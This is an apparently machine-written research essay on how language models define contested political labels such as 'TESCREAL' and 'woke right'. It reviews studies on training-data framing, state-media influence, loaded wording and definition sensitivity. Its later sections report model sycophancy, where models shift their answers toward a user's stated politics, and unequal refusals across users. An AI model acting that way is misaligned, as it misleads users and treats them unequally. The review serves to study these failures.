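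However, none of this directly measures whether a common fact is suppressing a rare one, and experiments that set up such a competition give more mixed results. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were. They report that the bias toward famous options is about as strong at 32 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion, and weaker but still present in leading models. Their main measure is the correlation between being right and choosing a less famous option. This is hard to interpret because in the hardest version of the test every wrong option is more famous than the right one, so any mistake counts toward the bias.

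Accuracy is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the wrong options were all less famous than the right one and 58.7% when they were all more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored about 45% in both cases. More famous wrong options therefore lowered the stronger models' accuracy more, which gives some support to Zhang and colleagues, but those models still answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B in both cases.

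Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models confuse similar people even when they know the facts that distinguish them. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked which scientist each described. They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 10 to 12% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 23.9% of the time with little reasoning and 6.2% with more. Across the models, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, so it had the facts but failed to use them when choosing. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no mistakes.

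Fame didn't explain these errors. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise, and every other setting showed the same pattern. Hu, Tong and colleagues suspect that specific associations matter more, such as a strong link between a scientist and a prize, but they couldn't see the training data, so this is a guess. If they are right, P is too crude a measure for political labels, and the strength of the link between "woke" and "left" would matter more than how often "woke" appears.

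Larger models probably know more rare facts and make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes comes from competition between things they know. So "larger models overshadow more" is probably wrong as a general statement about current chatbots. A very capable model could have read hundreds of articles on the woke right and still describe the woke left when a question mentions the woke right only in passing.

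### Forms of political conflation

Overshadowing applies most obviously when a model confuses a faction with its party or wider movement, because the faction's name often contains the movement's name. If asked what national conservatives think about free trade, a model might ignore the word "national" and describe the support for free trade that was standard among American conservatives for decades, even though many national conservatives want tariffs.

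The closest documented chatbot cases involve small or new parties, but they aren't quite examples of mixing up labels. In 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority compared several chatbots with established voting-advice tools. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Other parties, including the governing VVD, barely appeared. Prominent parties crowded out the rest, but the chatbots were recommending parties, not describing one as another. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, tested models on questions about German state elections. It found overconfident answers about the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a new party that had split from The Left. These included invented names, which is closer to guessing than to confusing one party with another.

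Models' confusion between similar names is better documented, at least for the names of people. AlgorithmWatch also found models combining facts about several people who shared a candidate's name. This still happens. Days before a provincial election in British Columbia, a candidate in West Vancouver-Capilano discovered that ChatGPT had repeatedly confused her with other women (Jäger, 2026, *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info*). Groups should be at least as easy to mix up, since the "woke right" and the "alt-right" share some members as well as part of their names, and groups have no birth dates or photographs to tell them apart.

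A model can also attribute to a movement the properties that its critics ascribe to it. For example, a model asked "Do TESCREALists want to build AGI?" could easily answer with a plain yes, because the articles that use the word mostly describe the whole bundle as driving the race to AGI. Some of the people Torres counts as TESCREALists do want to build it, but others, such as Yudkowsky, want to prevent it. The model would be applying a claim about the bundle to everyone in it, rather than confusing a rare phrase with a more common one. Brennan accuses Torres of the same overgeneralization. A model can check the claim against the many things effective altruists have written about themselves, but it has less to check against when a group is small and has published little.

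In the last form, a model confuses the person who coined a label with the people it describes. Lindsay's name appears in a large share of the articles about the woke right, and Torres's in most of those about TESCREAL. To take another hypothetical example, a model that has learned only that the name and the label go together might list Lindsay as a leading figure of the woke right. The mistake would be even easier to make with Torres, who once published with transhumanists.

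To avoid mixing up political labels, a model has to interpret small words such as "against," "rejects" and "former" correctly, and models often mishandle such words. In the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, with ten common statements for every rare one, Mistral's relative hallucination rate was 73.6% for questions that depended on the word "not," compared with 36.6% for questions about when an event happened.

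## Do models inherit the framing of the texts they learned a term from?

A model can distinguish a label from similar ones and still define it the way one side would. To estimate how often this might happen, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 texts about a label in a model's training data are hostile to the people it describes. Suppose too that the model has no other information about the label, and that the first few words of a definition settle its framing. If the model picks words in proportion to their learned probabilities, it gives a hostile definition 90% of the time. If it always picks the most likely words, it gives a hostile definition every time, and users never see the view expressed in the other 100 texts.

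A model can also work somewhere between these extremes, depending on its temperature, T, a setting that controls how strongly it prefers likely words to unlikely ones. With two competing framings, the formula is:

p(hostile) = 0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

This is 90% at T = 1 and 98.8% at T = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. So a model can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data as well as reproduce it.

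Real models also respond to the style of a prompt. A plain question such as "What does this word mean?" looks more like the start of a reference entry than of a polemic, so the model may rely mostly on the reference-style texts it has seen. That should help if those texts are balanced, but for "TESCREAL" one of them is Torres's own encyclopedia entry.

Post-training could change the result much more. If developers reward answers that say who uses a label and who rejects it, the model might learn to do this in, for example, 80% of its definitions. If 90% of the rest were still flatly hostile, the hostile ones would make up only 18% of all definitions. But the model first has to recognize that people dispute the label, and 900 texts that state the hostile definition as fact contain little evidence of a dispute. Post-training can also add a slant if graders prefer one side's wording.

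### What open training data contains

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers study open collections of web text instead. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies on whether governments influence models by controlling the press. In the first, the researchers compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open collection, with some 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets of articles "state-coordinated" media.

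A document counted as a match when it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that human readers would usually suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest were elsewhere on the web and usually shared only some passages, so the government's phrases had spread with no sign of who wrote them. A niche label can spread the same way when bloggers repeat Lindsay's or Torres's definition without naming its author.

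Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, instead searched another open collection, FineWeb, for pages from state media outlets' own websites and found 118 million. These made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, but 7.8% of the Belarusian ones and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. State media can therefore be a tiny part of the whole web and still a large part of a model's training text in one language.

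State media supplied a small share of English pages throughout, but the mix of outlets changed. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent publishers, which began blocking the programs that collect web pages while controlled outlets mostly did not. Similarly, if newspapers block these programs and advocacy sites allow them, a newer model may learn a political label from a more partisan set of texts than an older model did.

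For domestic politics, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training data and by factors of 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training datasets for OLMo 3. Left- and right-leaning documents together made up only about 5% of the pre-training data and half that share of the post-training data.

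The researchers also compared the stances in each dataset with the answers of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, and for OLMo 3 it was already above 0.9 before any post-training. These correlations are weaker evidence of inheritance than they appear, because each rests on just eight issues and the pre-training datasets are very similar. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's data about as well as its own. To show that different data produces a different model, researchers would need datasets with different stances.

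These figures describe mainstream politics. De Kock and colleagues had argued that toxicity filters remove extremists' own writing, so models learn about fringe groups from outsiders. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, found that plenty of this writing gets through the filters. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection used to train OLMo models. They had language models flag extremist documents under three definitions, then rechecked the results with another model. Mattheis, who specializes in extremist speech, read 30 of the flagged texts and judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech without an extremist narrative.

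From this they estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. Even if that is ten times too high, Dolma's roughly five billion documents would include hundreds of thousands of them. The estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's reading of 30 texts, and it could well be too low because nobody rechecked the documents the models had not flagged. It also doesn't measure how much outsiders have written about the same groups, and a definition should be affected by the balance between extremist and outside writing.

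### What happens when researchers change the data

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues ran an early test of whether models take on the political leaning of their training text. They further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2, both small and primitive by today's standards, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They then scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift they highlight was on the social scale, where training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, toward the liberal end. Most shifts were much smaller. The researchers had removed hateful posts before training, so ordinary partisan writing was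 enough to cause these shifts.

In their third study, Waight and colleagues did something similar with a larger model and a better comparison. They chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had seen very little Chinese text. They then trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
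- random Chinese web pages, excluding any that resembled the first two sets

Every copy then got the same English post-training so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model's answer in Chinese was the more favorable one almost 80% of the time. Training on web pages or other state news also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on other state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

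This is the best available causal evidence that a model's framing can follow that of its training texts. Comparing the two kinds of news is especially useful because both cover the same events under the same government, so the difference probably comes from how the scripted articles describe those events.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. The researchers also point out that models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and in this experiment the propaganda came last. In ordinary pre-training, 6,400 articles would be mixed in with billions of other documents and would presumably have less effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can repeat it on those models.

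### Slanted definitions

Evgrafova, De Langhe and colleagues (2025) asked models to write definitions, which neither earlier experiment did, so their paper, *Stance-aware Definition Generation for Argumentative Texts*, is perhaps the most direct evidence on disputed terms. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on example definitions from different dictionaries. Some copies learned from standard works such as Oxford and WordNet. One learned from Urban Dictionary, where the public defines slang and often adds jokes and opinions, and another learned from all of them together.

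The researchers then took sentences from online debates about abortion, gay marriage, the death penalty and assisted suicide, and asked each copy to define the topic as the sentence used it. Every sentence argued for one side. Two of the researchers read 1,000 of the definitions and marked whether each took a side and whether it explained the term clearly and accurately.

| Dictionaries used for training | Definitions that took a side | Of those, same side as the sentence | Judged clear and accurate |
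|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Dictionary only | 38.75% | 76.84% | 37.25% |
| All, including Urban Dictionary | 24.00% | 75.27% | 53.25% |
| All except Urban Dictionary | 5.50% | 35.42% | 79.75% |

With the same model and the same kind of debate sentences, training on Urban Dictionary made slanted definitions about seven times as common. When they took a side, it was usually the side of the sentence in the prompt. One such definition called assisted suicide "a euphemism for murder." Training only on standard dictionaries did not remove the problem entirely. That copy once defined abortion as "the act of deliberately killing a fetus," though readers may disagree about whether this is slanted. The two annotators also tended to mark slanted definitions as inaccurate, so the last column also partly measures slant.

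The model learned from Urban Dictionary to include the definer's opinion in a definition, but it took the opinion on abortion from the debate sentence, not from Urban Dictionary. A chatbot learns how to write definitions mostly during post-training. Evgrafova and colleagues' results therefore suggest that developers could reduce slant considerably by showing a model many sober definitions, even if none of them concerned the label in question.

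The experiment did not test the case where the slanted texts are in the training data and the user only asks what the term means. It also used famous terms. Llama 3's earlier training data surely included many neutral explanations of abortion, which may have limited the slant. The model would not have that protection with a label that appears almost entirely in polemic. However, this is a small model from 2024, and a current one may be better at separating a word's meaning from the opinions of the people who use it.

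### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so their other studies looked for traces of state media in those models' output. In the second study, they gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state's phrases therefore probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

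In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favorable to its subject without knowing which language the prompt had been in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged the answers instead of people, the gap was wider for larger models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

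The fifth study found the same pattern using real people's questions from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more favorable the models' answers about its government tended to be in the national language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favorable in the national language.

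These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on current models for a companion website. Every model they tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, so two years of better models and safety work have evidently not removed the effect. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed the state media phrases much more often than the older ones had. But they did not rerun the training experiment, so the evidence on current models is correlational.

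### Other explanations

Chinese text that no official wrote may still favor the Chinese government, because of what its writers believe or dare to say in public. This is probably part of the explanation, since random Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favorable to the government, though less so than scripted news did. It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the state and how much from writers' own views, because censorship also shapes what ordinary people publish. The control questions do rule out the possibility that models are just more positive about everything in Chinese.

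Another possibility is that governments influence the developers directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) distinguishes between biases that models pick up from a society's texts and restrictions that the state imposes on companies, as Chinese law does for politically sensitive content. Such rules can't easily explain the results for GPT and Claude, whose makers are American, but they may explain much of the behavior of Chinese models. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favorable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts, whether they asked in Chinese or English.

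A Chinese developer may use more Chinese text to train its models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) notes that a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. Outsiders who can see only the finished model can hardly separate these influences.

A slant from pre-training can survive ordinary post-training. Ceron and colleagues found OLMo 3's stances already in place before post-training, and the copies of Llama 2 gave different answers about whether China is an autocracy even though they went through identical post-training. Post-training could still, in principle, produce all of the differences between commercial models. Neither result shows what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model to be even-handed about disputed terms.

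A lopsided set of texts may also reflect the facts. Most of what outsiders write about Stormfront is hostile, and a model that calls the forum white supremacist is correct. When most writers condemn a movement, they may have looked into it and found something worth condemning. With "TESCREAL" and "woke right," people disagree about whether the hostile description is accurate, and counting texts can't settle the disagreement. Evidence that a model's framing follows its training data is a reason to say where the framing comes from, but it doesn't prove that the framing is wrong.

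### From state media to a small label

Polemic about a niche label is usually hostile and may be scarce, whereas state media praise their subject in enormous volume. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest under three conditions, which niche labels only partly meet.

The first condition is enough text. Few labels of this kind appear in as much text as a national press produces, but a model's definition of a label probably depends on each side's share of the texts that mention it. That share can be high even when the total is small.

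The researchers also expect more influence when the institution always phrases its key ideas in the same way. Torres's list of seven ideologies fits this well because its acronym fixes their order, but "woke right" does not, since even Lindsay has defined it in several ways. A model trained on those definitions might learn their shared contempt more reliably than any one of them.

English does not meet the third condition, which is that the language be scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. But a newly coined word can work a little like such a language, since almost everyone who writes "TESCREAL" learned it directly or indirectly from Torres and Gebru. A question containing the word should lead a model to draw mainly on their account, much as a question in Chinese leads it to draw on Chinese text. "Woke right" would have a weaker effect because both of its words are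 common.

There is little evidence on whether models absorb hostility as easily as praise. For countries with the freest press, models were sometimes slightly harsher about the country in its own language, and Waight and colleagues connect this with the demand for negative news in competitive media markets. Feng and colleagues used partisan news and Reddit posts that presumably contained many attacks, but they tested the models' positions on issues, not how the models treated opponents.

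An experiment could close most of this gap. Researchers would invent several dozen small political movements with made-up names, such as a group that wants to reform the calendar, and fix the facts about each. They would then write texts about every movement, all consistent with those facts, and vary four things:

- the number of texts, from ten to 10,000
- the share that is hostile, from half to all of them
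- whether the texts say who coined the label and who rejects it
- whether the hostile texts repeat one definition or use many

For some movements, the one-sided texts should be favorable, to test whether praise and attack have equal effects. The researchers would spread all the texts throughout the pre-training data of an open model such as OLMo 3, rather than adding them at the end as in the Llama 2 experiment. One model can learn many invented labels, so a single training run could cover most of the combinations. A second run with the names swapped would show whether some names sound worse than others.

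Researchers would then ask the model in neutral words what each label means, many times, both before and after post-training. Readers who don't know the experiment's design would mark each definition as hostile, friendly or neutral, and note whether it attributes the view to anyone. If 90% of the training texts about a label were hostile, a share of hostile definitions near 90% would mean that the model reproduces the balance of its sources, and a share near 100% would mean that it exaggerates their slant. If the share was high before post-training and low afterward, that would mean developers can correct the slant without changing the training data.

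Because the movements would be fictional, neither the model's earlier knowledge nor real differences of opinion could explain the results. Real labels would still need a separate test, because invented movements have no equivalent of the writing by Torres's former allies or Lindsay's enemies. The researchers could train one copy of the model on everything available about "woke right" and another on the same material without the articles by Lindsay and his supporters, then compare how the two define the term.

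## How far does the answer depend on the user's wording or definition?

People rarely ask about a political label in neutral words. Someone who asks why the woke right is obsessed with victimhood is using one side's term and assuming that side's description is correct. The wording of a question can therefore slant a model's answer, as can the texts the model was trained on.

### Swapping one term for its rival

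Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested this with pairs of questions that differ only in their contested terms. One version of a British item proposes military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion." The other replaces those descriptions with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation." The dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten topics, such as immigration, abortion and the war in Gaza. It includes questions for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic is covered for every country.

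The researchers put the questions to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one format, a model rated its agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. In the other, it answered an open question in up to 50 words, and three models placed the answer on the same scale. The size of the effect is

F = (mean stance with one side's terms) − (mean stance with the other side's terms)

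and it is positive when answers move toward the side whose terms the question used. F was positive for every model in both formats and averaged 0.74 points.

A second set of questions had slanted premises instead of slanted terms. These had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, although the format mattered a great deal:

| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, agree/disagree | 1.10 points | 0.51 points |
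| Terms, open question | 0.66 points | 0.31 points |
| Premises, agree/disagree | 0.76 points | 0.66 points |
| Premises, open question | 1.68 points | 1.22 points |
| Pairs where the terms reversed the side supported, agree/disagree | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Pairs where the terms reversed the side supported, open question | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Swapping the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, averaged over the two formats. GPT-6 Luna produced most of the closed models' reversals. It reversed in 20.9% of pairs in the agree/disagree format, while the other two closed models reversed in at most 0.9%. The exact rates for open questions are uncertain, since the open-weight figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored the answers. But random variation can't explain the pattern, because at most 1% of those pairs reversed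 in the unexpected direction.

The effect also varied by topic, from 1.10 points for Gaza to 0.28 for immigration. On open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the closed models moved only about a third of a point and almost never changed sides. They might do even better in ordinary use, since the researchers tested them with reasoning turned off.

### Why this doesn't prove inherited framing

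The training texts may well explain part of these results. "The Kiev regime" presumably appears mostly in writing hostile to Ukraine, so a question containing the phrase could lead a model to give a similarly hostile answer, much as models gave more pro-government answers to questions in Chinese in the experiments by Waight and colleagues. There are at least two other explanations.

The paired terms may differ in meaning. "Unprovoked" is a claim about who started the war, and a person could reasonably favor helping the victim of an unprovoked attack while being less sure about helping a "regime." A model that disagrees with a loaded statement may also be rejecting its wording rather than the policy. This could be why nine of the ten models shifted more in the agree/disagree format, which left no room for explanation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested terms can carry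 different assumptions and claim only that models are sensitive to loaded wording.

The premise questions are less equivalent. One American item states that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart states that immigration depresses wages. These are separate factual claims, and a person could consistently accept both. The open versions are questions about how immigration has these effects, so a model that simply answers them appears to endorse the premise.

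The model may instead be agreeing with the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines this behavior, known as sycophancy, as aligning with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective answer. A third part of POLI-SHIFT kept the questions the same and changed the supposed user's biography. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

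Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found larger changes with six models and 500 divisive survey questions. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models seemed to treat users as left-leaning by default. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

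It isn't clear that models generally adjust their answers more for conservatives, though. In POLI-SHIFT, GPT-6 Luna's answers shifted about three times as far for a liberal user as for a conservative one, relative to its answers to a user described as ideologically neutral.

A loaded term can reveal a user's politics almost as clearly as a biography, so sycophancy and inherited framing predict the same shift in the model's answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the user disown the term, for example by saying that a relative keeps using it. If the answer still shifted, sycophancy would be a poor explanation.

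For rare labels, the wording of the question probably affects whether inherited framing or sycophancy shapes the answer more. Someone who asks what "TESCREAL" means has given little sign of agreeing with Torres, and the model has few other texts to draw on, so inherited framing should matter more. Someone who asks whether Sam Altman isn't just another TESCREAList has made their opinion fairly obvious, which makes sycophancy more likely.

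### Loaded words and named sources

A loaded word can also count against the person who uses it. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of a set of German factual claims with a euphemism, a harsher synonym or a more neutral counterpart. They kept 930 pairs in which human annotators thought the facts had not changed. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, then labeled each claim true or false.

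The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of the new word changed the odds of a "true" verdict, controlling for the verdict on the original claim. Words the annotators considered judgmental lowered the odds for every model, by between 46% and 87%. A reduction of that size would cut a 50% chance of a "true" verdict to between 11% and 35%. Whether the new word leaned left or right mattered much less, with a significant effect in only three models and not always in the same direction.

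Instructing the models to evaluate the claim objectively did not remove the effect of judgmental words. The effect became somewhat weaker in three models and stronger in two. With this instruction, the sixth model, Llama 4 Maverick, failed to give a valid answer to 92% of the claims, so Jakob and colleagues left those results out.

Some of these verdicts may have been right. The annotators' rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but "puppet" adds the claim that someone else controls it. The annotators also often disagreed about which words were political. Still, the results suggest that a model asked to check "TESCREALists fund AI research" might be more skeptical than if the claim named the same people neutrally. In POLI-SHIFT, loaded terms pulled answers toward the side that uses them, whereas here they made claims less believable to the models, whichever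 side the terms favored. The tasks differ, since POLI-SHIFT asks for a position on policy and this one asks whether a claim is true.

Models can also judge a text differently when the prompt names its supposed author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement, often falsely, to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

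When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about six points. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek and 14 for Grok 2, but by less than three for o3-mini.

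The models' explanations suggest that they were rating how well an opinion fitted its supposed author, not whether they agreed with it, and that the low scores did not come from simple hostility to Chinese people. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 did much the same with a call for universal health care attributed to an American.

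These models are old, and their explanations may not reflect what actually drove the ratings. But the result matters for contested labels because saying who makes a claim is an obvious remedy for one-sided definitions. A model told that Torres wrote a definition might rate it based on the views it associates with critics of effective altruism.

### Does supplying a definition help?

A user or developer could try to avoid these problems by defining the label for the model. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested whether models follow such definitions. They collected 25 definitions of six concepts from published research and had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 apply them to the same texts. The models judged whether each text met the definition, did not meet it, or lacked the information needed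 to tell.

For two definitions d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (texts labeled differently under d and d′) / (texts labeled under both)

Definition sensitivity is the average of this rate over all pairs of competing definitions. Any change of wording might alter some labels, so the researchers also paraphrased seven of the definitions without changing their rules and calculated the same average for the paraphrases. The ranges below cover the three models.

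| Concept | Labels changed by a competing definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

Switching to a competing definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing the original, so the models were responding to the definition's content and not only to its wording. In one news report, gunmen killed an army general outside his home. All three models labeled this terrorism under a definition that does not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not under one in which the main victims are generally civilians, where all three cited the general's military role.

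Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases for protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, which probably raised the percentages for all three terms. Hate speech scored low partly because few of the texts came close to it. No model labeled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. The 61.0% for fake news comes from Sonnet, which gave nearly every text the same label under most of the definitions. The texts were single sentences that lacked the facts some definitions require, so this figure is weak evidence of how Sonnet reads individual texts.

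Definitions that contradict a word's usual meaning are probably harder for models to follow. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, warned that a model might apply the meaning of "protest" it learned in training instead of the researcher's definition. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small open models on classifying political events. Detailed definitions and examples raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. But listing the same definitions in reverse order changed 21.2% of the answers. When the researchers attached each definition to a different category's name, every method scored below 0.2, though this test is flawed because parts of the prompt still used the old names. Even so, if a prompt defines "woke right" as something unlike "woke", a small model might easily revert to the familiar sense.

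The definitions in Mamaev's study also contained fairly concrete rules, such as a minimum of 50 protesters. Lindsay used "woke right" to mean, among other things, "a romantic attachment to authority," which has no such threshold. A model applying that meaning would have to infer much more about who fits, and rewording the definition might change many more labels.

A model that follows definitions perfectly still needs a way to choose between them. Under Torres's looser definition, a TESCREAList is anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies in TESCREAL, while the stricter one requires endorsing most or all of them. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist but rejects the other five ideologies meets only the looser definition. Supplying either definition would make a model's answers more consistent, but it would assume an answer to the question people are arguing about and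 ignore the objection that the label shouldn't be used at all.

### When the question contains an outsider label

A user who asks about an outsider label has already used one side's word, often without knowing it. Many will have just read "TESCREAL" in an article and want to know what it means. The model can't avoid the word, but it can explain it without adopting it as its own description of anyone.

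If a user asks why the woke right is obsessed with victimhood, an answer that adopts the framing would list reasons for the obsession. Scolding the user by saying that "woke right" is a smear would be no more neutral. A better answer would explain in a sentence that critics such as Lindsay use the phrase for people on the right who they say organize around group grievance, and that most of those people reject the label. It would then discuss what particular people have said about being victims, since that is what the user wanted to know.

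Quietly replacing a polemical label with a more polite one doesn't work. If a model substitutes "effective altruism" for "TESCREAL", its answer covers only one of the seven ideologies and omits the claim that they belong together. "Woke right" has no polite substitute, because the people called that don't share a single self-description.

A model can also treat users unequally by refusing some of them more often than others. In the biography part of POLI-SHIFT, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 25.5% of prompts from conservative users and 16.2% from liberal users. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 41% of the biography prompts, mostly because it wrote an overview of the issue instead. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had to exclude those results, but an overview may be the most useful reply for a user who asks about a disputed label.

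The low reversal rates of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite show that a model can hold a fairly steady position when the terms change. But a steady position isn't necessarily neutral, since a model that described effective altruists as eugenicists whether or not the user said "TESCREAL" would have an F of zero.

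## What happens when a web search finds mostly partisan pages?

When a chatbot can search the web, the wording of a question also affects which pages it draws on. Searching works well for ordinary news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six search-backed chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting, and the best systems got more than 90% right on a multiple-choice test. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right page, not from faulty reasoning. A search for a contested label can find plenty of relevant pages and still mislead, because most of their writers may be on one side.

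### From question to citation

When a user asks what "TESCREAL" means, the chatbot first turns the question into one or more search queries, which will almost certainly contain the word. Those queries miss most of what effective altruists and transhumanists have written about themselves, since they seldom use the word. A search for "effective altruism" would find those pages, but a user who has just come across the acronym doesn't know to ask for them.

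A search engine then ranks the pages that match. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) lists some of the signals engines use, such as the text on each page, the wording of links, and what earlier users searched for and clicked on. These signals help predict which pages will satisfy a user, but they don't show whether the results cover both sides of a dispute. The order matters a great deal to human searchers, since fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to the second page of results.

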